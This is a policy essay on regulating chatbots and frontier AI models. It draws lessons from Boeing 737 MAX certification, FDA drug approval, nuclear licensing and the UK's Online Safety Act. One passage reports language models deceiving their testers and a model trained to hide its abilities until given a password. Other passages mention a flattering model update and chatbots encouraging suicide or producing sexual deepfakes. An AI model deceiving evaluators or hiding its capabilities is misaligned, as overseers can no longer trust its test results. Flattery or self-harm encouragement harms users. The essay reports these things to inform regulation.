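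On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

Most 737 MAX pilots had not known that MCAS existed. Boeing had not classified it as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer attention from the FAA. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not report this test result to the FAA, and no rule required it to. It also kept delivering aircraft after it knew that the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of them.

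Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as proof that the regulations were defective, and it is hard to disagree, because a list of requirements protects people only from the failures its writers considered.

### Boeing's staff as the FAA's inspectors

The FAA has long appointed some manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough engineers to check everything itself. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) says that these employees reported directly to the FAA before 2004. Under the later arrangement, the FAA authorises a unit inside the company. The unit chooses its own staff, company managers supervise them, and the FAA makes spot checks.

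The FAA made few spot checks. Government auditors found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing this work at manufacturers and had reviewed the work of nine of them in the 2014 fiscal year. Under the earlier arrangement, the FAA had also missed 45 certification failures, which audits found from 2005 to 2008. In one case, there was no evidence that anyone had carried out critical tests on an engine component. Reporting directly to the regulator is therefore not enough if the regulator lacks the staff to check the work.

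At Boeing, one of these employees agreed in 2013 to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would attract less scrutiny from the FAA and require less pilot training. In 2016 another raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems central to both crashes. He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to solve them.

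FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts in several disputes about other designs. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents said the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% thought it would not address safety concerns.

The committee called this regulatory capture. It could happen without bribery or bad intentions because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, the FAA depended on what they told it, and the people in between depended on Boeing for their careers. Any regulator of complicated products will have to borrow expertise from the companies that make them. The danger grows when the company can promote or dismiss the experts it lends, and when nobody at the regulator can tell when those experts are wrong. An AI regulator would start with a wider knowledge gap between itself and the companies than the FAA had.

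Clark and Hadfield, who were affiliated with OpenAI at the time, would give this work to private inspection companies that compete for business under government supervision. Inspectors would then no longer answer to a manufacturer's managers. But a manufacturer that chooses and pays its inspector could look for a lenient one, so the government would still need enough experts to notice lax inspections.

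### The 2020 reforms and the missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. The FAA can fine managers who put pressure on those employees. The Act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and required the FAA to issue a rule mandating safety management systems, which are formal programmes for finding and reducing hazards. The FAA did not issue that rule until April 2024.

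By then another 737 MAX had failed. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane as it climbed through 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The panel landed in a Portland neighbourhood, and investigators who examined it found that four bolts had been missing before the flight, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

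Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel in September 2023 so that colleagues could repair some rivets, but had not completed the required paperwork. Someone closed it the next day, when none of the specialists trained for the job were at work. Because there was no record that anyone had opened it, nobody inspected it afterwards. Michigan Public (2025) reported that any one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident, and that investigators never learned who had left them out.

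The board blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee its workers. It also found that the FAA had not made Boeing correct repeated problems with its records of removed parts. AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report* lists the FAA's inadequate oversight and audits among the contributing factors. Boeing's safety management system was still voluntary, and the FAA did not formally supervise it.

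The reforms had focused on how the FAA approves designs, but this fault arose in the factory. The rest of the system still responded well. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within a day and later stopped Boeing from increasing production. The investigators criticised the FAA as well as the manufacturer, which would have been much harder if they had worked for the FAA.

### A certificate for AI models

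*Certified Safe* proposes an aviation-style process for the most capable AI models. A new federal agency, perhaps inside the Department of Energy, would run it. The process would cover any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. No model had reached that threshold when the proposal came out in August 2024, but several have since.

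| Stage | What the company does | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Discusses its plans and reports how much computing power it expects to use | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | Submits the design, data, timetable, predicted abilities, safety measures and security arrangements | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Tests saved versions of the model and plans the final safety tests | Which requirements the finished model must meet, and whether to pause training |
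| Showing compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the results meet each requirement | Whether the evidence is good enough to allow release |
| After release | Reports incidents and continues testing | Whether to inspect, fine, or suspend or revoke the certificate |

Manufacturers don't need permission to build a prototype aircraft. *Certified Safe* proposes that AI companies get permission before training a model, mainly because a finished model is a file that a foreign state could steal, and because companies can use a model internally without releasing it. A board of officials and independent experts would examine the company's security and its predictions of what the model will be able to do at various points in training. If a model a third of the way through training already matched the best in the world, the board could stop the training. A company that underestimated its model's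 abilities would risk a pause, while overestimating them would mean paying for unnecessary precautions.

During a model's training, the regulator would write a certification basis, as the FAA does for aircraft. Its requirements should be specific enough to test, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test of social bias. The company would run most of the tests. The regulator would have full access to the model so that it could repeat a sample of them, without announcing which ones in advance, and it would also build up a private set of its own tests. If the model passed, the company would receive a document listing the model's permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal.

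Several of these measures address the failures at Boeing. Secret retesting makes it harder to hide a bad result, and the proposal also recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. It argues that AI companies would have more reason than Boeing to follow the rules. An aircraft manufacturer can sell an old design for decades, but an AI company needs approval for a new model every year or two, so it has to keep the regulator's trust.

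The proposal's answer to the shortage of experts is less reassuring, because it closely resembles the arrangement that failed at Boeing. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. *Certified Safe* suggests that an AI regulator could manage with fewer by handing much of the work to applicants and using automated tests from the developers it trusts most. Only senior supervisors would then need rare technical skills.

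*Certified Safe* is candid about other difficulties and grades them by depth. It considers five of them deep, meaning that the process cannot work without much more research:

- catching companies that release or secretly use an uncertified model
- writing a list of requirements that covers every serious danger
- proving that a model meets them
- keeping the computing threshold useful as training becomes cheaper
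- avoiding delays that would cost the United States its lead in AI

It cites a forecast that training a model as capable as one at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would have cost over $150 million in 2024, will cost $1 million by 2028. If so, the regulator would have to either let dangerous models through or inspect many small developers.

### How well the comparison holds

Engineers agree on what counts as an aircraft failure, and they understand the physics well enough to predict many failures by calculation. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits expected casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001. Nobody could calculate such a figure for a chatbot, and people do not agree on what counts as failure, since a blunt answer that helps one person may devastate another.

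An aircraft also behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is on board, but a language model may not. *Certified Safe* cites experiments in which language models deceived the people testing them, and others in which researchers trained a model to hide its abilities until it received a password. A company could use the second method to cheat, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with software that recognised laboratory conditions. The certification of the 737 MAX went wrong in the part of aviation most like a chatbot, the interaction between software and a surprised person.

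Aircraft designs are fairly stable, and manufacturers need approval for significant changes. OpenAI, by contrast, adjusted its models several times in early 2026 alone. Under *Certified Safe*, a company would tell the regulator about further safety training and repeat some tests, but the service would normally stay open meanwhile. This probably would not have stopped the flattering GPT-4o update, because a regulator would have caught the problem only if its requirements had covered flattery, which OpenAI's own tests did not. Requiring full approval for each change would be safer in some cases, but it would also delay repairs, including the one that removed the flattery. Still, the MAX shows the risk of allowing changes without full approval, since Boeing had built up its design through half a century of changes to an approved aircraft.

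Plane crashes are hard to miss. A chatbot can lead to bad decisions or broken friendships across a million private conversations without anyone seeing a pattern. Suicides are visible, but it is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to one.

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. Similarly, only a few companies train frontier models, so the number of certificates would be manageable. But thousands of businesses build products on those models or on open-weight models that anyone can download. A companion app on a small model could fall below the *Certified Safe* threshold, however many children used it. When an industry has so few manufacturers, a regulator may also hesitate to obstruct one as important as Boeing.

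Pilots, passengers, airlines and manufacturers all lose from a crash, and this shared interest helps explain why competing airlines exchange safety information. Chatbot companies also want to avoid deaths and lawsuits, but they have less reason to avoid flattery, because users tend to come back for more of it. The flattery may harm someone the user has quarrelled with, who is not a customer.

### Investigators and near-miss reports for chatbots

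Crash investigation and confidential reporting would transfer to chatbots much better than certification, because neither requires an agreed definition of a safe chatbot or delays a release. After the deaths linked to Character.AI, an investigator with the NTSB's powers could have demanded the design documents and published an explanation, regardless of any private settlement.

Such an investigator would have one advantage over crash investigators. If the company has kept the transcript and the same version of the model, staff can rerun the conversation hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time, to find out what produced a dangerous reply. That would require a rule on keeping old models and records, with strict limits on who may read private chats. The investigator would also have to work faster than the NTSB, which took 17 months to reach its conclusions about the Alaska Airlines flight.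 A chatbot company may replace its main model several times in that period, so short preliminary findings within weeks would be more useful to other companies than a perfect report on a model no longer in use.

A reporting system modeled on NASA's would suit the people who notice problems early. The OpenAI testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update had no confidential public system to report them to. Engineers at AI companies could also use it, as could teachers and doctors who see the same strange advice several times. NASA became involved because pilots distrusted the FAA, so whoever runs a system for AI should have no power to punish the people who report.

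Reports are useless if nobody acts on them, as the near misses around Washington showed. A chatbot reporting system would need someone with authority to order changes, or at least a rule requiring companies to respond publicly to its warnings by a deadline.

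## Medicines and nuclear power: permission before sale and the cost of delay

Before selling a new medicine in the United States, a company has to prove that it is safe and that it works, while the manufacturer of a new airliner only has to show that the design is safe. People who want licences for AI admire the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because it can keep some of the world's richest companies out of the market until they produce good evidence. Opponents of licensing point to patients who die waiting for new medicines to be approved, and to nuclear power, where American utilities cancelled almost every reactor they ordered after 1973.

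### How a drug reaches the market

A drug company begins with laboratory and animal tests, then sends the FDA a plan for testing the drug on people. The agency has 30 days to object. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to between 20 and 100 volunteers, mainly to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they try it on up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 can involve thousands, and researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug, a placebo or an existing treatment. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

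FDA staff reanalyse the trial data and can inspect the clinics that ran the trials and the factory that makes the drug. After an initial check of the application, they aim to finish a standard review in about ten months and an urgent one in six. Approval covers a defined use, such as treating moderate arthritis in adults. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote it for them. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can order more studies, require stronger warnings or withdraw its approval.

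Congress granted most of these powers after disasters. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A 1938 law made companies show that a drug was safe, though they could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time.

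Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly demanding better safety data. In 1962 Congress required companies to obtain explicit approval and to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide had been safety. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Three years later, Congress gave the FDA the power to order studies and new warnings after approving a drug.

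### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can err by releasing a harmful product or delaying a useful one. Suppose it can release a product now or spend another year on tests that will settle whether the product is harmful. Waiting deprives people of a benefit *D* if the product is good, and releasing it now does harm *H* if it is harmful. When the probability of harm is *p*, the expected loss is *p* × *H* from releasing it and (1 − *p*) × *D* from waiting. The two are equal when *p* = *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*), so the approver should release the product if the probability of harm is below that figure.

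The figures in this table are illustrative. In the first row, a harmful product does 75 units of damage a month for a year, until the tests expose it.

| Situation | Cost of delaying a good product | Cost of releasing a harmful one | Release if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Patients die while they wait | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| People recover most of the lost benefit later | 20 | 900 | 2% |
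| Monitoring exposes the harm, and the maker withdraws the product after a month | 100 | 75 | 57% |
| Nobody can recall the product, and the damage lasts ten years | 100 | 9,000 | 1% |

A chatbot that runs on its maker's computers looks like the fourth row, since OpenAI replaced its flattering model within days. But that row applies only if somebody notices the harm. If a chatbot slowly damages its users' friendships, the first row fits better, or even the last. A dangerous open-weight model belongs in the last row because its developer cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded.

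Officials may give more weight to the harm from approving a dangerous drug than to the harm from delaying a useful one. People harmed by a drug can be identified, and their families and lawyers can speak for them. When a patient dies who would have lived with an earlier approval, usually nobody finds out. That gives a regulator a reason to be too cautious, even if its staff mean well.

### The evidence on drug delay

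The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of this caution in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before the 1962 law to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. The actual number fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70, and he blamed the law for most of the drop. He found little sign that the law had kept useless drugs off the market. He estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

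New drugs had become scarcer in other countries too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had much looser rules. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law probably reduced innovation, but by less than Peltzman thought. His claim about useless drugs also looks weak, because by 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products from before the 1962 law to be ineffective.

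Practolol, a heart drug that doctors could prescribe in Britain but not in America, illustrates both errors. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who did much to publicise America's "drug lag", estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its British maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s after they damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens.

Much of the delay came from a shortage of staff. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. But the deadlines may have made some approvals less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008)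 found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline, though the agency disputed their data.

The fees also gave the industry influence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, but that figure fits the drug programme, and the share for the whole agency is nearer half. Every five years the FDA negotiates with companies over how to use the money, and it meets them far more often than it meets the public. The president can also dismiss the FDA's commissioner at any time.

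An AI licensing office with too few experts would cause the same delays as the understaffed FDA of the 1980s, without necessarily catching more of the dangerous products. Fees from AI companies could solve the staffing problem, but only a handful of companies would pay them.

### The nuclear commission

The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna has called for an AI body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Many critics of licensing regard that commission as a warning. It opened in January 1975, and companies need its permission to build and run a reactor. The first reactor to go from application to operation under the commission was Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began supplying power in 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for the commission's review. Meanwhile, Americans kept burning coal, which kills far more people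 per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

Reactor orders were already collapsing before the commission existed, and well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the simplest version of this story does not fit the timing. Orders fell because growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7% a year, slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, while high interest rates made large projects more expensive.

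Later projects also had problems that licensing does not explain. Vogtle's owners received their licence in 2012 after waiting about four years, but construction took another 11 years and the cost more than doubled. The commission approved NuScale's design, but the first customers abandoned their project in 2023 after the expected price of its electricity rose by about half.

But regulation helped raise costs. New safety rules forced companies to redesign plants already under construction, and to pay engineers and supervisors while the work stood still. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020) that indirect costs like these accounted for 72% of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. They could not attribute all of that to regulation, and poor management certainly contributed.

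The commission's duty was to prevent accidents, and nobody there had the job of counting deaths from coal plants that reactors might have replaced. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission so that it would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI licensing law could include a duty not to needlessly limit the benefits of AI from the start.

The commission gets most of its money from industry fees. By law the president can remove its five members only for cause, but President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without stating a cause.

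### An FDA for AI

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt made the best-known early case for copying the FDA. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and potential for harm, keep the riskiest off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective, and restrict how people could use them. In a shorter 2016 version, he gave self-driving car software as his example of an algorithm that might need trials. He also argued that the United States had waited for tragedies before strengthening the FDA and should not wait for them again.

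His comparison has one strength. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without fully understanding how it worked, because trials had shown it was effective. A regulator could likewise judge a language model by its results, even if nobody could explain its billions of internal numbers.

The FDA's power, however, comes from controlling the moment when a drug goes on sale. The AI Now Institute found no equivalent moment for AI. A company can use a model internally, build it into an existing service or buy it from someone else. If every firm that develops AI for its own use needed a licence, the rule would cover retailers such as Walmart. Since June 2024, judges have also no longer had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress would therefore have to spell out the new agency's powers, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. AI Now Institute's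 *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* also warns of "check-box certification", in which companies satisfy a list of formal requirements and regulators neglect the powers they already have.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford (2024) doubt that licensing is feasible. They examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. In their policy brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, they argue that licensing would require a dedicated agency, clear rules on who needs a licence and standards for testing models before sale, which could all take years to create. Licensing might also burden small developers most and leave the market to a few rich companies. Many of the same concerns apply to auditing. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against standards that accountants have agreed on, but there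 are no agreed standards yet for what a chatbot should do.

The lack of standards is a more serious objection than the one about time, which applies to every new institution. Standards are lacking because a chatbot has no single purpose. Researchers know what an arthritis drug is for, so they can recruit people with arthritis, give some of them the drug and compare their pain after, say, 12 weeks. A trial could also establish whether a chatbot relieves depression, but a regulator would learn almost nothing from it about the same chatbot's advice on shares or a landlord's duties.

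*Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator license only the uses a company has tested. But users decide what to ask a chatbot, so they could still use it for untested purposes. When a patient takes a medicine for an unapproved purpose, a doctor has usually considered the decision, but a chatbot user has no one in that role.

The FDA is considering a way round this problem for medical products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency drew on the training and licensing of doctors, who, like generative AI, have no single intended use. Doctors pass examinations, practise under supervision and face periodic checks.

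An AI product would first go through standard tests of its knowledge, safety and communication. It might then run in a real clinic without affecting care, so that doctors could compare its answers with their own decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which would mean relying on what the fourth row of the table above describes.

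This is probably the most promising idea for a product with many uses, but it has gaps. Lenz points out that the paper does not explain how a company should define what its product must do, which has to happen before anyone can set a pass mark. A product built on another company's model may also change whenever that company updates it, while a doctor remains recognisably the same person after the examination. The tests would cover only medicine. The paper changes no rules, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do all this.

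### The FDA and therapy chatbots

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's outside advisers on digital health met to discuss generative AI for mental health. The chair limited the discussion to products intended as medical devices, which excluded general chatbots. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI to treat mental illness.

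The FDA asked its advisers to imagine a chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. They thought it could help people who would otherwise wait for care. They wanted trials that compared it with something better than a waiting list, measured how patients coped with daily life and counted the danger signs the chatbot missed. Such trials are possible. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the meeting that his team's chatbot, Therabot, had reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in a randomised trial, though under close supervision, with his staff monitoring every message.

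The advisers saw more risk in the imagined product if people could buy it without a prescription, still more if it also made the diagnosis, and the most if it handled several conditions. They were very uncomfortable with children using it without a clinician. A general chatbot has more uses than any version they considered and needs no prescription, yet the FDA had left it out of the discussion.

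Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, defended that choice in January 2026. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) quoted him as saying of products like ChatGPT that only provide information, "we're not going to outrun that lion". He said the agency would guard against major safety concerns but would not shut a product down over one wrong answer.

In the same month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can read users' medical records, and said it was not for diagnosis. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that a company cannot escape regulation just by stating what its product is for. In practice, companies mostly have escaped it. MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots remained outside the FDA's remit, and quoted a lawyer who said most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

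The FDA has relaxed its rules for some companies that do admit to offering treatment. Its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* lets selected companies supply unapproved devices to patients in a new Medicare payment scheme if they collect data on the results and later apply for approval. The FDA expects to select up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine, one of which is depression and anxiety. It may also waive rules on informed consent and ethical review, which is surprising when the safety of these products is still in question.

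In August MedTech Dive reported that two mental health companies had joined the FDA pilot. One of them, Limbic, offers 20-minute phone therapy sessions with an AI voice. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, which relies largely on the company's account.

The FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from Congress's audit office. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used one for mental health advice in 2025. Limbic gave the FDA more than 100 pages of evidence to enter a supervised pilot for Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65. A company that never calls its general chatbot therapy does not have to send the FDA anything, even if the chatbot gives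 a 14-year-old the same kind of advice.

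## The United Kingdom: many regulators and a gap for standalone chatbots

A chatbot that does not search the web can fall outside the United Kingdom's online safety law, much as a general chatbot can avoid the US medicines regulator if its company says it is not for medical use. British ministers are now closing the gap in the online safety law. The time they have taken helps in judging the British approach of relying on existing authorities instead of an AI regulator.

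### The decision to have no AI regulator

In March 2023 a government white paper set out a policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. Each would apply five principles in its own field: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Ministers gave the principles no legal force because they worried that new duties would hold back innovation.

The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, had already made this argument in 2020. It decided against a new AI regulator because it would overlap with bodies that already had to deal with AI, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. But the committee doubted that those bodies would cope without central guidance. It wanted a government advisory unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to provide that guidance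 and to have its independence protected by law. The government never passed such a law. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still thought the sectoral approach was right, according to its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. If the Ohio man with three questions for his chatbot lived in Leeds, his ibuprofen question would point to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and his shares question to the Financial Conduct Authority. His deposit question might have no regulator, because anyone in England may give general legal advice.

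Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, argues in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that many regulators without AI expertise look like "no competent regulator at all". That is unfair to larger regulators such as Ofcom, the communications regulator, which has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Computer Weekly quoted a milder criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who said AI is regulated "only incidentally and not well".

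### Cooperation and testing without legal powers

Four of the regulators meet in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that the members share what they know, hold events for industry and politicians, and help companies whose products concern several of them (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). They had recently gathered evidence on AI agents.

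The forum cannot give a company orders or overrule a member. It also leaves out most of the 13 regulators. If bad training made a chatbot give careless answers about both medicines and shares, only one of the two responsible regulators would belong to the forum. Breeze thought four members was about right, partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate.

The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has technical knowledge that most regulators lack. It tests new models before and after release, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute cannot demand access to a model, make a company report an incident or delay a release. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do.

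Breeze said the institute's work was very helpful to Ofcom, which has no powers over the "upstream layer" where companies develop models. Britain has sensibly divided the work between people who understand models and regulators who understand their uses, but only the regulators have legal powers.

### Two similar chatbots under different rules

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and pornography providers. They must protect everyone from illegal content, and most must also protect children from some kinds of legal content. The government introduced the bill in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Ofcom counted 1.8 billion British visits to ChatGPT in the first eight months of 2025, up from 368 million in the same months of 2024.

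The Online Safety Act can treat two chatbots differently even when they give identical replies. Suppose a man tells two chatbots that he wants to die, and both encourage him to kill himself. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain. The first chatbot searches the live web, so it counts as a search service. Its operator must already have assessed the risk of illegal content and taken steps to reduce it, and Ofcom can investigate and fine an operator that has not. The second chatbot composes its reply from what it learned in training and gives users no way to share it, so its operator has no duties under the Act.

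The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport makes much the same comparison in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The distinction suited websites, where the main danger was what users posted or what a search engine found, but it makes little sense for software that writes the dangerous text itself.

The Act covers some chatbots. ChatGPT falls under it because it can search the web, and in November 2024 Ofcom explained in an open letter that the Act also applies where users create chatbots for other users, as they do on Character.AI. Simple companion apps and image generators are more likely to fall outside it. Whether the law protects someone can therefore depend on a feature that is unrelated to the danger and that a company could switch off.

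### Ofcom and the two versions of Grok

In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X, Elon Musk's social network. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), people had reportedly used Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. The Act applied to X because its users post content for each other. Ofcom also wanted to know whether X had properly considered people's privacy.

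Grok is also available as a standalone service outside X, which DCMS acknowledged Ofcom could not investigate in the same way. Someone could use the standalone service to make a fake nude of a colleague and send it to the whole office by other means, harming the colleague just as much as if the version on X had produced the picture.

In June, after the investigation had begun and months after xAI had promised to improve, Grok still hosted sexualised fakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Ofcom (2026) published an update on the case in October, and the government's description of the case in December mentioned no penalty.

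Having several regulators did help in one respect, because the ICO's remit covers personal data wherever a company processes it, whether or not a chatbot searches the web or lets users share pictures. The ICO was working with Ofcom on Grok by February. Data protection law is a reasonable tool against fake pictures of identifiable people, but it is poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that encourages suicide.

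### Closing the gap

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers bring more AI services under the Online Safety Act. Rough noted that they had not used this power by October. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how, not whether, to close the gap, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation proposes a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. It covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and agents that act on a user's behalf.

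Operators would have to assess the risk that their service produces illegal content, and reduce it. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. OpenAI's maximum would be about $3.5 billion if all its projected revenue for 2026 counted. The £18 million limit would apply to companies with revenue below £180 million, and a fine that size could exceed several years' income for a small companion app.

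The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. That would be about 12 to 22 months after February 2026, when Breeze told Parliament that some chatbots and image generators did not fall squarely within Ofcom's remit. Ofcom's open letter of November 2024 had already shown where its remit ended, although the letter was guidance and not a call for new law. The regulations would come at least 26 months after that letter, and possibly more than three years after it.

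New duties may not apply as soon as ministers publish the regulations. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects it to be fully in force only by mid-2027. Ofcom has blamed its pace on its legal obligations, including consulting, gathering robust evidence, considering human rights and hearing companies' objections. The lawyer Graham Smith, who quotes this explanation in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), thinks the Act was always likely to take years because it required Ofcom to write dozens of documents. A new AI regulator would probably face similar obligations, and would have to hire staff first. Extending the rules to chatbots should be quicker, because Ofcom can adapt its existing guidance on illegal content.

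Rules in force do not guarantee results either. In *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited a report in which Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties took effect.

### Harms that are not illegal

The duties that ministers have announced would cover only illegal content. They would not apply when a chatbot makes a lonely person dependent on it, pressures her to stay when she says goodbye, tells her that she was right in every quarrel, or recommends a worse hotel, because none of these is a crime.

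Children could also be less protected on a standalone chatbot than on a social network. The Act already requires many services to protect children from some legal material, such as posts that promote eating disorders. If the new regulations cover only illegal content, a standalone chatbot could praise a 14-year-old's extreme diet without breaching the rules, unless the praise amounted to a crime.

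False information is mostly outside the Act as well. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom can deal with it only when it amounts to a crime, such as foreign interference in British democracy. Parliament had deliberately left out legal content that harms only adults, and he knew of no other British body that regulated it.

Emotional dependence would be hard to add to this system because the Act mostly regulates by category of content. Dependence can develop over months of conversation in which no single message would worry an inspector. A regulator would have to examine how the chatbot is designed, including what it remembers, how it reacts when people leave and what its training rewarded. The regulator would also need data on the heaviest users. DCMS points out that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm harder for parents and regulators to find. Section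 248 deals mainly with illegal content, so rules on dependence would probably need another Act.

### What the regulators told Parliament about money and powers

The February hearing brought together Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law. All three said technology was moving faster than law and regulation, but they agreed less about money.

Breeze said Ofcom had the resources to keep up. William Malcolm of the ICO said his office could always do more with more resources, but worked within its budget. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before its spending review, but had not done so with her commission. She thought ministers should fund the existing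 regulators properly before doing anything else.

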